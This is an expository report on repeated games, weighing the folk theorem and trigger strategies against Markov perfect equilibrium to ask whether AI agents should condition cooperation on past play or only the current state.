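# Whether AI agents in repeated interaction should condition cooperation on history or only on the current state

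## Repeated games, histories and states

A repeated game models agents who face the same choice together again and again. Game theorists use it to study price competition, shared fisheries, treaties and, more recently, software agents that deal with people and with one another. Repetition matters because an agent can base its behaviour on what the others did before. It can reward help and punish harm, and partners who foresee this have a reason to behave well that they would not have in a single meeting. An agent can also ignore the past and respond only to the current state. Economists have long argued over which behaviour to assume in their models. The designers of AI agents face the choice in practice, because they decide what an agent remembers and how it uses that memory.

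### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play the game, some against the language model GPT-5.2 and some against each other. If both players cooperated, each earned 30 points, which economists call the reward (R). If both defected, each earned 17, the punishment (P). If only one defected, the defector earned 37, the temptation payoff (T), and the cooperator earned 0, the sucker's payoff (S).

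When the game is played once, defecting earns 37 instead of 30 if the partner cooperates, and 17 instead of 0 if the partner defects, so defecting is better whatever the partner does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Each player then earns 17, though both would have earned 30 by cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other would earn each player an average of 18.5, only slightly more than mutual defection.

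When the same two players play this one-round game repeatedly, it becomes the stage game of a longer game. The history is everything the players have observed so far. Here it is the list of both players' past actions, because both see every action without error (mistakes are introduced later). The number of possible histories grows from four after one round to 1,024 after five. A strategy gives the probability of cooperating after each possible history. It must cover even histories the player never expects to see, because these include the cases in which a threat would be carried out.

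The discount factor δ is the weight of the next round relative to the present one. It can represent patience in an endless game or the probability that there is a next round. Anwar and Georgalos used the second interpretation, with each round followed by another with probability δ = 0.8, so the game lasted five rounds on average. Multiplying the discounted sum of payoffs by 1 − δ puts the whole game on the same scale as a single round. With δ = 0.8, the rounds then have weights of 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and so on, which add up to one.

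It is important that the players never know they are in the last round. The lecture slides *Repeated games* give the standard argument, using a prisoner's dilemma of fixed length. In the last round, the players have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Since nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, both defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

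### Grim trigger and tit-for-tat

A few strategies recur throughout the literature. Always-defect defects in every round. Trigger strategies cooperate until a deviation occurs and then switch to a punishment. The harshest of these is grim trigger, which cooperates until either player defects and then defects forever. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last action. The table adds always-cooperate for comparison, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

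| Strategy | First round | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the player itself defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always-defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |

Suppose that both players use grim trigger. As long as neither departs from it, each earns 30 a round. Now let one of them defect. It earns 37 in that round. From the next round on its partner defects for good, and the best it can do in reply is to defect as well, for 17 a round. Counting from the round of the defection, its average is

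0.2 × 37 + 0.8 × 17 = 7.4 + 13.6 = 21.

Cooperating is worth 30, so the defection does not pay. In plain points, the defector gains 7 once and then loses 13 in every later round, of which there are four on average. The general condition is that R must be at least (1 − δ)T + δP, which one can rearrange as

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 7/20 = 0.35.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, does the same check for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and gets 0.5. If both players have δ = 0.4, grim trigger would sustain cooperation in the first game but not in the second.

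So far this shows only that a pair of grim triggers is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game: neither player gains by changing its plan at the outset. This doesn't guarantee that a player would actually carry out the punishment in its plan. Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stricter concept, which Maskin and Tirole (2001) define in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions* as a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium after every history. This excludes empty threats. Grim trigger meets this standard because, once anyone has defected, each player expects the other to defect forever. A player who cooperated anyway would earn 0 instead of 17 in that round and change nothing afterwards.

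Tit-for-tat played by both sides is a Nash equilibrium at δ = 0.8, but it is not subgame-perfect. Against a tit-for-tat partner, always defecting brings 21 a round, as before, and alternating between defection and cooperation brings 37/1.8, or about 20.6. Both are worse than the 30 from steady cooperation, so tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself. After a single defection, however, tit-for-tat requires the injured player to defect while the other, copying last round's cooperation, cooperates. The roles then switch every round without end, and the injured player averages about 20.6. If it cooperated instead of punishing, both would return to cooperation and it would earn 30, so it has no interest in carrying out the punishment.

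Both players always defecting is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Repeating a Nash equilibrium of the stage game is always subgame-perfect, because no player can gain in any round by deviating, and a deviation doesn't change how anyone plays later. Anwar and Georgalos point out that cooperation is therefore not guaranteed even when cooperative equilibria exist, because the outcome depends on what each player expects of the other. The folk theorem shows that the number of equilibria is very large.

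### When the situation itself changes

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the possible payoffs are the same in every round, but many real situations change as the agents act. A stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, can model such changes. In each round, the players see the current state and choose their actions, and their payoffs depend on both. The state and actions also determine the next state, sometimes with an element of chance. The history of a stochastic game includes past states as well as past actions.

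In a simple example, two fishing fleets share a stock. When the stock is high, restraint and overfishing have the same payoffs as cooperation and defection above. When it is low, every payoff is a tenth as large. The stock is low after any season in which at least one fleet overfished, and high after a season in which both held back. If the stock is low this season, what the fleets can catch from now on doesn't depend on which of them overfished last season. The payoff-relevant state consists of the facts at a given moment that affect present or future payoffs and options, regardless of who did what before. Here it is the level of the stock.

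A state-only strategy prescribes an action based only on the payoff-relevant state. A history-dependent strategy can prescribe different actions after two histories that lead to the same payoff-relevant state. For example, when fish stock is low, it might prescribe restraint if the southern fleet caused the shortage and overfishing if the northern fleet did. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every player uses a state-only strategy.

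Players who condition only on the current state can sometimes sustain cooperation. Suppose both fleets hold back at every stock level, with δ = 0.8. Each earns 30 a season at high stock. A fleet that overfishes once takes 37 and then faces a poor season before the stock recovers, which brings its average down to about 27. At low stock, overfishing does even worse, averaging about 20 against 25 for holding back. Mutual restraint is therefore a Markov perfect equilibrium here, but so is mutual overfishing. Restraint holds without either fleet punishing the other, because overfishing today makes next season worse for the fleet that did it.

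The plain repeated prisoner's dilemma has no fish stock, and its payoffs and options are the same in every round, so it is a stochastic game with a single state. A player whose strategy depends only on the state must therefore cooperate with the same probability in every round, whatever has happened. Let q be the partner's fixed probability of cooperating. Cooperating then earns 30q in a round, and defecting earns 37q + 17(1 − q). Defecting earns 17 − 10q more, which is between 7 and 17 points. Since the partner's later behaviour does not react, no future loss offsets this gain, and the best reply is to defect every time. The same is true for the partner, so permanent defection is the only equilibrium in state-only strategies. Raising δ does not help, because a player who cares more about the future still cannot influence what the partner does later.

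Garrido-Merchán states that for any stage game, when players ignore history, the equilibria of the repeated game are exactly those in which they play a Nash equilibrium of the stage game in every round. The result concerns pairs of strategies, so a single state-only strategy can still do well against a partner that uses history. Always-cooperate, for example, earns 30 points a round against grim trigger. Two always-cooperate players would cooperate forever, but either could earn 37 points a round instead of 30 by switching to always-defect, so they are not in equilibrium.

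### Two meanings of "Markov" and of "state"

Some research papers use "Markov" and "state" in ways that blur the distinction just drawn. *Payoff Control in Repeated Games* (Tan, Su and colleagues, 2021) defines a "Markov strategy" as one whose action depends only on what the players did in the last round, so tit-for-tat counts as Markov. *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (2019) uses a more descriptive name for the same class of rules, "memory-one strategies". *Memory-two zero-determinant strategies in repeated games* (2020) uses "state" for the players' joint action in a round, while in *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium* (2023) the state is the list of actions in the last several rounds. With two players and two actions, a one-round memory gives four states and a two-round memory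 gives sixteen.

Memory-one strategies are sometimes called "Markov" because, if both players look back only one round, the outcome of each round fixes the probabilities for the next, and the sequence of outcomes is a Markov chain. But what the partner did last round does not change the payoffs or options in the prisoner's dilemma. This report therefore treats a memory-one strategy as history-dependent if its action varies with the last round, and uses "Markov" only for strategies that depend on the current state alone. This distinction disappears if the state is defined as the entire history. Garrido-Merchán shows that every repeated game whose players see all actions is a stochastic game under that definition, and he calls the statement a tautology. A neural network with no internal memory also plays a history-dependent strategy if its input includes the partner's last move and its output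 varies with that move.

The second confusion arises from describing a strategy as a small machine. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* defines a finite automaton as a device with a finite number of internal states. Each state prescribes an action, and the next state depends on the current one and on what the other players do. Grim trigger needs two states, "cooperating" and "now punishing", while always-defect needs one. The lecture notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* draw grim trigger with a box for each "state of the player" and arrows for the transitions between them.

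"Now punishing" describes a player's plan and doesn't change the payoffs or options of the game. It does affect the partner, who will earn 17 or 30 depending on it. Garrido-Merchán computes the best reply to tit-for-tat by treating the opponent's next move as the state of an ordinary one-player decision problem, which is legitimate when the opponent's strategy is fixed. But the opponent's internal state matters only because the opponent has chosen to let its behaviour depend on the past. Maskin and Tirole call this "bootstrapping", where each player conditions on some variable only because others do. A fish stock would still be low if both fleets forgot who had overfished, whereas a past defection would have no further effect if both prisoners forgot it.

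### The question

Two histories of a repeated prisoner's dilemma can lead to a sixth round with the same payoffs and the same 0.8 chance of a further round. In the first, both players cooperated in all five rounds. In the second, both cooperated for four rounds, and then the partner defected in the fifth. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat cooperate after the first history and defect after the second, whereas a state-only player does the same thing after both. The question is whether an agent should ever act differently after two histories that leave the same payoffs and options.

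Maskin and Tirole defend state-only strategies partly by arguing that "bygones are bygones", meaning that players should play two equivalent continuations of a game in the same way. In the running example, two agents who follow this principle earn 17 points a round, while two agents playing grim trigger earn 30. This comparison assumes that each player knows what the other wants. If a player does not know, a past defection is also evidence about its partner, and Maskin and Tirole accept that beliefs should then change in response to behaviour. Those who would condition cooperation on the past also disagree about which part of it to use: the whole history of dealings with this partner, a record of how the partner treated others, or the motives inferred from its conduct.

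## The case for conditioning on history

An agent whose behaviour never depends on how others have treated it gives them no reason to treat it well. In the plain repeated prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to such an agent is to defect in every round, however patient the partner is. Against a player who uses grim trigger, a sufficiently patient partner does better by cooperating. This works whether or not the player has a taste for revenge, as long as the partner knows that the player will act differently after a defection.

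The fishing fleets are a partial exception, since a fleet that overfishes has a poor season itself even if the other fleet never reacts. A state-only agent is safe to the extent that its environment penalises whoever harms it. Where it doesn't, the agents have to impose any penalty themselves, and the folk theorem describes how much they can achieve that way.

### The folk theorem

The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. It is stated in terms of feasible payoffs and minimax payoffs. Average payoffs are feasible if the players can reach them by mixing outcomes of the stage game, for example by taking turns. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest average the others can hold it to when it plays its best response. In the running example this is 17, because a partner who defects in every round holds the player to at most 17, and the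 player can always get at least 17 by defecting. No player can get less than its minimax payoff in equilibrium, since it could secure that much by itself.

*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) begins with the classical version of the theorem. For any feasible payoffs that give every player more than its minimax payoff, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with those average payoffs if the discount factor δ is close enough to 1. In the proof, the players follow a path of play that yields the target payoffs. If one of them departs from the path, the others hold that player to its minimax payoff forever. The player gains once by departing but loses in every later round, so a sufficiently patient player stays on the path.

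This version allows threats that players may not want to carry out, because holding someone to its minimax payoff can hurt the punishers too. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a milder threat in which the players respond to a deviation by repeating a Nash equilibrium of the stage game forever. No player gains by departing from that punishment, so the equilibrium is subgame-perfect. If the players are patient enough, the threat sustains any feasible payoffs that every player prefers to those of the stage-game equilibrium.

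Grim trigger is Friedman's construction applied to the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection there pays each player exactly its minimax payoff, so no harsher threat exists, and Friedman's result covers everything the folk theorem does. In other games, Friedman's result can cover less. For example, two firms that choose how much to produce can hurt each other far more by flooding the market than by returning to ordinary competition. As Fudenberg and Maskin point out, Friedman's theorem doesn't establish that the firms can sustain an outcome in which one produces as if it had moved first and the other serves the rest of the market.

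### Making harsh punishments credible

Someone has to carry out the harsher punishments. One solution is to punish anyone who fails to punish, then anyone who fails to punish them, and so on. Aumann and Shapley, and separately Rubinstein, had shown that this works for players who do not discount the future. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which it fails when players do. A player who departs from the path gains 1 and then earns 0 a round during its punishment, while the partner who punishes it earns −2 a round. The partner will accept this only under the threat of a longer punishment, and whoever enforces that one must face a still longer threat. Each level requires more patience than the last, and the required discount factors converge to 1, which no player who discounts the future can reach.

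In their remedy for two players, both players respond to any departure by holding each other to the minimax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, then return to the original path. If either departs during the punishment, it starts over. Each player accepts the punishment because completing it is the quickest way back to the higher payoffs.

In the running example with δ = 0.8, a single round of mutual defection is enough to deter defection. A defector gains 7 points now and loses 13 in the next round, which is worth 0.8 × 13 = 10.4 points today. A player who cooperated during the punishment round would earn 0 instead of 17 and would then face another round of punishment. Unlike tit-for-tat, this rule is therefore subgame-perfect, and it brings two players back to cooperation after one bad round. It needs δ of at least 7/13, or about 0.54, compared with 0.35 for grim trigger, because a shorter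 punishment deters only more patient players.

With three or more players, there may be no set of actions by which everyone holds everyone else to the minimax payoff at once. Fudenberg and Maskin then use three phases:

1. All players follow the target path. If player j departs from it, phase 2 begins.
2. The others hold j to its minimax payoff for enough rounds to wipe out its gain.
3. Play then settles permanently on a new path, on which every player except j receives a small bonus.

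If any player k deviates during phase 2 or 3, phase 2 starts again with k as the target. The bonus gives punishers a reason to continue, since one who stops early becomes the next target and permanently loses its bonus. Punishing lowers a player's payoff for a fixed number of rounds, while the bonus lasts forever, so a patient player keeps punishing without an endless series of escalating threats.

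Such a bonus is possible only if the players' payoffs can move separately, a condition called full dimensionality. In Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample, three players each choose one of two actions. Each earns 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so the minimax payoff is 0. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium has an average payoff below 1/4. Because the three always earn the same, punishing one player hurts the punishers equally, and any bonus for the punishers also rewards the offender.

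None of this takes a long memory. A player has to know only which phase the game is in, how many rounds of punishment remain and who the target is. According to Fudenberg and Maskin, Dilip Abreu proved that players who discount future payoffs lose nothing by using such simple punishments, which depend on who deviated last but not on anything earlier. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) raises a separate objection, that players may agree to call off a punishment that hurts them both.

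### Games with a changing state

In a stochastic game, a player who deviates may gain a better position as well as a better payoff, which can make deterrence harder. *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (Dutta, 1995) nevertheless proved a folk theorem for a wide class of these games. Later work made irreducibility the standard condition. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) defines a game as irreducible if no single player can prevent it from reaching any given state. More precisely, for every player and every pair of states, there must be a chain of steps from the first state to the second, and the other players must be able to give each step some chance of happening whatever that player does.

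Under this condition, the current state matters little to patient players, because the game can always return to the others. As δ approaches 1, the feasible payoffs and the minimax payoffs approach values that don't depend on the starting state. Punishments and rewards then work as they do in an ordinary repeated game. This can fail if the game has an absorbing state, which it can never leave. Fudenberg and Yamamoto note that any one-shot game is the first round of a stochastic game that then moves into an absorbing state. Players can't reward or punish first-round behavior after that move.

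The two fishing fleets fail the condition, since either can keep the stock low forever by overfishing every season. They would meet it if a low stock sometimes recovered by chance. Cooperation can still be possible when the condition fails, as it is for the fleets, but the general theorem no longer guarantees it.

Strategies can also combine history and state. In Fudenberg and Yamamoto's proof, players follow a state-only rule until the game returns to its starting state, then use what happened in between to decide how to continue. Their theorem covers players who see public signals of one another's actions instead of the actions themselves. Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin had shown in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994) that noisy signals suffice in ordinary repeated games if they distinguish one player's deviations from another's.

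Agents can sometimes sustain cooperation by conditioning on past states alone, without seeing each other's actions. *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues, 2009) describes a game in which two players take turns acting, and the state is whose turn it is. The player whose turn it is can choose a selfish action, which gives each player 1, or a generous one, which gives the other player 3 and themselves nothing. Neither sees what the other chose. The turn passes to the other player with probability 0.9 after the selfish action and 0.1 after the generous one. Two players who condition only on the current state would always choose the selfish action. Two patient players who track how long each turn lasts can come close to 1.5 each, because a player whose turns keep ending quickly has probably been selfish. If both actions passed the turn with the same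 probability, players could not infer generosity from the sequence of states, and 1 each would be the only equilibrium payoff.

### A prisoner's dilemma with two states

In *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games*, Vespa and Wilson (2017) designed a small stochastic game in which players who condition only on the current state achieve some cooperation, and players who condition on history achieve more. The two states, Low and High, could represent levels of a fish stock or a reservoir. Each state is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs in US cents. The game starts in Low, and the discount factor δ is 0.75.

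| Actions of players 1 and 2 | Payoffs in Low | Payoffs in High | Next state after Low | Next state after High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 100, 100 | 200, 200 | High | High |
| C, D | 30, 125 | 130, 280 | Low | High |
| D, C | 125, 30 | 280, 130 | Low | High |
| D, D | 60, 60 | 190, 190 | Low | Low |

Both players must cooperate to reach High, but only one needs to cooperate to stay there. A state-only player who doesn't randomise has four possible rules. For each rule, the next table gives the discounted average payoff from the start when both players use it, and the profitable deviation from it.

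| Rule used by both | Average payoff | Profitable deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate in both states | 175 | Defect in High |
| Cooperate in Low, defect in High | 138.6 | None |
| Defect in Low, cooperate in High | 60 | Defect in High |
| Defect in both states | 60 | Cooperate in High |

Joint cooperation earns 100 once and 200 from then on, for an average of 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 200 = 175. It fails as a state-only equilibrium because a player who defects in High earns 280 instead of 200. The state remains High because the partner cooperated, and the partner keeps cooperating because its rule ignores the defection. The player can therefore gain the extra 80 cents in every round without losing anything later.

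Defecting in both states fails for the opposite reason. If the game is ever in High, two defectors earn 190 once and 60 in every later round, an average of 92.5. Either player could get 130 a round by cooperating, because one cooperator is enough to keep the state High. Unconditional defection by both players is therefore not an equilibrium here, though it always is in the plain prisoner's dilemma.

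That leaves cooperating in Low and defecting in High. The players build up the stock in Low and run it down in High, so play alternates between the two states. Each player gets 100 in Low and 190 in High, and the discounted average starting from Low is (100 + 0.75 × 190)/1.75, or about 138.6. A player who defects in Low gets 125 but delays the move to High by a round, so its average falls to about 135.2. A player who cooperates in High preserves a state that its partner exploits, and averages 146.1 from that point instead of 151.4. Since both deviations lower the player's average, this is the game's only symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium.

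A trigger closes the gap between 138.6 and 175. Both players cooperate in both states until either one defects, and then switch to the state-only equilibrium. A player who defects in High still gets 280 that round, but expects an average of only 151.4 from the next round on. Its total is 0.25 × 280 + 0.75 × 151.4, or about 183.6, which is less than the 200 it gets by cooperating. The threat is credible because the punishment is an equilibrium. Vespa and Wilson report that this trigger works for δ of at least 0.623. Their payoffs imply the condition 18δ² + δ − 8 ≥ 0, which puts the threshold slightly higher, at about 0.64. Their δ of 0.75 is above both thresholds.

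Grim trigger's threat of permanent mutual defection would not be credible, because a punisher in High would rather cooperate and keep its 130. A harsher punishment is credible. After a player breaks cooperation, both players defect in Low from then on, while in High the offender cooperates and the injured player defects. In High the offender gets 130 a round and the injured player 280, so the punisher benefits from punishing, much as in Fudenberg and Maskin's third phase. The offender submits because defecting would reduce its payoff to 92.5. With this threat, joint cooperation needs a δ of only about 0.53.

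None of this follows from the general folk theorem. Either player can block the move to High by defecting and the move to Low by cooperating, so the game is not irreducible. A player's minimax payoff is 60 if the game starts in Low and 130 if it starts in High.

The way the state changes also affects how severe a punishment is. Vespa and Wilson (2019), in *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, kept the same transition rule but chose payoffs for which defection in both states is the only equilibrium in strategies that depend on the state alone. They compared this game with one in which a coin toss decides each new state. When they raised the temptation to defect in High by 50 cents and lowered the lone cooperator's payoff by the same amount, full cooperation remained an equilibrium under the first rule but not under the coin toss. Players who punish each other by defecting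 also push the game into Low under the first rule, whereas under the coin toss they still spend half their rounds in High, so the punishment is weaker. The state therefore strengthens a history-dependent threat in this game, but it could not sustain cooperation without one.

### How much the theorem leaves open

The folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible between patient players, but not that it will occur. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection remains an equilibrium at every δ. Fudenberg and Yamamoto observe that if all the others ignore past play, ignoring it is also a best reply. A responsive agent therefore gives others a reason to treat it well only if they expect it to respond. An agent that plays grim trigger against a committed defector loses 17 points in the first round and gets nothing in return.

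*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczon, Vespa and colleagues, 2025) describes a measure of how confident an agent must be in its partner before it risks cooperating. The measure, which experiments have supported for the two-player prisoner's dilemma, is the range of beliefs about the partner for which unconditional defection beats an attempt at conditional cooperation. If the partner in the running example plays either grim trigger or always-defect, then with δ = 0.8, grim trigger earns 30 against the first and 13.6 against the second, while always-defect earns 21 and 17. Grim trigger is therefore the better choice if the probability that the partner is a conditional cooperator is at least 27%. With δ = 0.4, grim trigger earns 30 and 6.8 and always-defect earns 29 and 17, so the required probability rises to 91%, even though cooperation is still an equilibrium.

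The same threats that sustain fair cooperation can sustain unfair arrangements. Suppose the players in the running example repeat a three-round cycle. Both cooperate for two rounds, and in the third the first player defects while the second cooperates. Any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual defection. The first player averages about 32 points a round and the second 20. The second player is most tempted to defect in the round just before it is exploited. With δ = 0.9, defecting then would bring it an average of 19, while continuing the cycle brings it 20, so it continues. It would prefer the equal split, but refusing the unequal one would leave it with 17.

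History can even leave a player worse off than state-only play. Vespa and Wilson show that in their two-state game, with δ = 0.75, one player can cooperate in High forever while the other defects, in equilibrium. This produces the highest total payoff the game allows, 410 cents a round in High compared with 400 under joint cooperation. Counting the first round in Low, however, the exploited player averages 122.5 and the other 235, while the symmetric state-only equilibrium would have given each of them 138.6. The exploited player keeps cooperating because of the threat of permanent defection in Low if it ever lets the stock fall. The average gain from conditioning on history is therefore a poor guide to how the players divide it, and an agent that is good at responding to threats may accept exploitation under one. In Vespa and Wilson's experiment, though, most subjects aimed at efficient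 play, many of them at joint cooperation.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a known last round rules out cooperation, by the backward argument given earlier. That argument depends on the stage game having only one Nash equilibrium. Fudenberg and Maskin cite work by Benoît and Krishna in which a stage game with several equilibria yields results like the folk theorem even in finitely many rounds. To see why, suppose the running example had a third action, "withdraw". If both players withdraw, each earns 5, and if only one does, both earn 0. Mutual withdrawal is then a second Nash equilibrium, because a player who deviates from it alone earns 0 instead of 5. Now suppose the two play exactly two rounds without discounting. They plan to cooperate in the first round, then both defect in the second if both cooperated, or both withdraw if either defected. Keeping to the plan earns 30 + 17 = 47, while defecting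 in the first round earns 37 + 5 = 42. The plan works because both second-round outcomes are Nash equilibria, so the players can credibly use one as a reward and the other as a punishment.

Doubt about the partner can do the same in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Maskin suppose that each player has a small chance of being "crazy", meaning committed to grim trigger whatever its interests. With n rounds left and no defection so far, an ordinary player who defects earns at most 37 + 17(n − 1) from then on. If it plays grim trigger instead, it earns 30n against a committed partner and at worst 17(n − 1) against an ordinary one. If the chance that the partner is committed is 5%, cooperating is better whenever 0.05 × (13n + 17) is more than 37, which holds for n of 56 or more. In a game of a thousand rounds, two ordinary players would cooperate for at least the first 945, because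 neither can rule out that the other is committed.

This restores cooperation but does not narrow the range of outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that varying the kind of commitment players suspect can produce approximately any payoffs the infinite game allows, however unlikely they think that commitment is. In a long finite game, a slight chance that each player is committed to the three-round cycle above would support the unequal split, just as a slight chance that each is committed to grim trigger supports the equal one.

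## The case for conditioning only on the current state

Under the folk theorem, patient players can sustain almost any outcome, from equal cooperation to one-sided exploitation, so the theorem is little help in predicting how two firms will set prices. Many applied economists therefore assume that firms respond only to the current state of the market, and look for a Markov perfect equilibrium. This assumption makes their models easier to solve, and its defenders also argue that rational players would behave this way.

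### Which histories count as the same

The state is obvious in the fishing example, but in other games the analyst has to work it out. This looks circular, because a past defection matters to a player if its partner is going to react to it. Maskin and Tirole avoid the circularity by sorting histories of the same length into groups and asking whether a player would need to tell apart two histories in the same group if everyone else treated them alike. A grouping is consistent if any two histories in the same group leave the players the same options, and if each player ranks its plans for the rest of the game the same way after both, provided the others' strategies depend only on the group.

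Putting every history in its own group is always consistent, but coarser groupings usually are too. Maskin and Tirole prove that there is a single coarsest consistent grouping, and its groups are the payoff-relevant states. The proof uses the fact that when the other players stop distinguishing between two histories, a player has less reason to distinguish between them. *Payoff-Relevant States in Dynamic Games with Infinite Action Spaces* (Greinecker, 2009) extends the result to infinitely many actions and to players who cannot condition on the date. In games that look the same from every round onwards, Maskin and Tirole also want strategies to ignore the date.

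They give a simpler test for a broad class of games. Two histories belong to the same group if each player's total payoff after one equals its total after the other, multiplied by a positive constant, plus an amount that the player cannot influence. In the introduction's two five-round histories of the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose partner always cooperated has collected 150 points, and one whose partner defected in the fifth round has collected 120. If play from the sixth round on is the same after both histories, the two totals stay 30 points apart, ignoring discounting. The histories therefore belong to the same group, as does every other history of that length. The constant allows for changes of scale. If some event doubled all later payoffs, a state-only player would have to play as before, even though twice as much was at stake.

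Suppose a player's partners all use state-only strategies. The past then affects the player's payoffs, options and partners' behaviour only through the current state. A plan that is best from that state after one history is also best after any other, so the player always has a best reply that is itself state-only. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, therefore, no player gains by being the first to use history, even if all of them are able to. Maskin and Tirole show that such an equilibrium exists whenever players have finitely many actions in each round and discount the future at a constant rate.

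The guarantee fails against a partner who uses history. Always cooperating is a best reply to grim trigger as long as nobody has defected, but after a single defection the best reply is to always defect. To do well in both cases, a player has to know whether anyone has defected. Sometimes a state-only rule falls short from the first round. Garrido-Merchán works out the replies to tit-for-tat with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor of 0.6. Always cooperating yields a discounted total of 7.5 and always defecting yields 6.5, but alternating between defection and cooperation yields 7.81. A fixed probability of cooperating yields at most about 7.54, when the player cooperates five times in six.

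### Simplicity and sharp predictions

According to Maskin and Tirole, Markov strategies are "the simplest form of behavior that is consistent with rationality". Markov strategies also make analysis easier, because there are usually fewer equilibria to choose from and fewer parameters to estimate, and the effect of each state variable is easier to see. In *A Theory of Dynamic Oligopoly* (1988), Maskin and Tirole applied the idea to price wars. In their model, a firm cuts its price to win back customers, whereas in a repeated game with triggers it may do so to punish a rival. They thought the first account was closer to real price wars.

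Assuming that players condition only on the current state does not always give a unique prediction. The fishing fleets have one Markov perfect equilibrium with restraint and another with overfishing. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, the only Markov perfect equilibrium is permanent defection. But a unique prediction is useful only if it is right, and players have no reason to condition only on the current state just because it makes the analysis simpler.

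Players would have a reason to condition only on the current state if remembering history were a burden. *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Abreu and Rubinstein, 1988) models players who each choose an automaton and prefer fewer internal states as well as higher payoffs. Even a slight preference for fewer states stops a pair of grim triggers from being an equilibrium. Neither ever enters its punishing state, so either player could remove that state and earn the same payoff with a simpler machine. That machine would always cooperate, so its partner could then defect without being punished. A pair of tit-for-tat players fails to be an equilibrium for the same reason.

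Cooperation can still survive if the machines use their punishments during normal play. One machine that does this starts by defecting, switches to cooperating once its partner has also defected, and goes back to defecting whenever its partner defects while it is cooperating. Two such machines both defect in the first round and cooperate from then on, so each averages 27.4 in the running example with δ = 0.8. No machine of any size does better against this one. A single-state machine can only defect every time, which averages about 25.9, or cooperate every time, which averages 0. The pair is therefore in equilibrium as long as the penalty for the second state is less than about 1.5 points a round. So penalizing complexity rules out threats that players never carry out, but still allows strategies that depend on history.

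The case for Markov strategies, which condition only on the current state, is stronger when players take turns. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013), in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, credit Jehiel, and Bhaskar and Vega-Redondo, with showing that players who want to economise on memory must use Markov strategies in such games.

Ariel Rubinstein has objected that state-only play makes beliefs strangely rigid. Suppose two people are bargaining, and one of them is supposed to demand half of the surplus in every round but instead demands 60% for 17 rounds in a row. Under the state-only assumption, her partner still expects her to demand half in the eighteenth. If he thought she was following a simple fixed plan, he would expect her to demand 60% again. Maskin and Tirole reply that this example is about players who are unsure of each other's preferences,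 and they accept that beliefs should respond to behaviour in that case. This is a substantial concession, because agents who meet in practice seldom know each other's preferences. It allows a state-only agent to study its partner's past closely, provided it uses the past only as evidence about the partner's preferences.

### Small private shocks and short memories

Maskin and Tirole also appeal to the principle that "minor causes should have minor effects", partly because their definition of a state is sensitive to tiny differences in payoffs. If payoffs differed by a millionth of a point from one history to the next, every history could be a separate state, and a state-only strategy could depend on anything that had happened. They would therefore keep only those equilibria of the altered game that are close to a Markov perfect equilibrium of the original, and they prove that such equilibria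 generally exist. This protects the concept against small changes in the model, but the principle gives players little reason to ignore a defection, which is a major event for anyone who expects a partner to retaliate.

Bhaskar and colleagues offer a strategic argument for conditioning only on the current state. They argue that models are approximations and always omit some of the players' private reasons, such as a slight preference for one action on a given day that nobody else can see. An equilibrium is called purifiable if behaviour close to it is still an equilibrium after one adds small, independent private shocks of this kind to the payoffs. They prove that players condition only on the current state in every purifiable equilibrium of games where players move one at a time and all of them, except possibly one, can see only a limited stretch of the past.

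Their example is a shop that faces a new potential competitor in every round. If the competitor stays out, both get 1. If it enters, the shop can accommodate it, which gives the competitor 2 and the shop 0, or fight, which gives the competitor 0 and the shop a loss. We set that loss at 1 and the shop's discount factor at 0.8. The shop remembers every round, while each competitor sees only the previous one. If nobody used the past, the shop would accommodate and every competitor would enter.

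There is also an equilibrium in which nobody enters. The shop would fight any entry with probability one half, whatever has happened before, so competitors are indifferent between entering and staying out. They stay out unless the shop accommodated someone in the previous round, in which case the next one enters with probability 0.625. This makes the shop indifferent between fighting and accommodating. Fighting costs it 1 today but keeps competitors out afterwards, while accommodating costs nothing today but makes the next one more likely to enter, and its average payoff is 0.6 either way. Competitors expect the same treatment whatever the shop did last time, so they are willing to punish accommodation in this way only because they are indifferent about entering.

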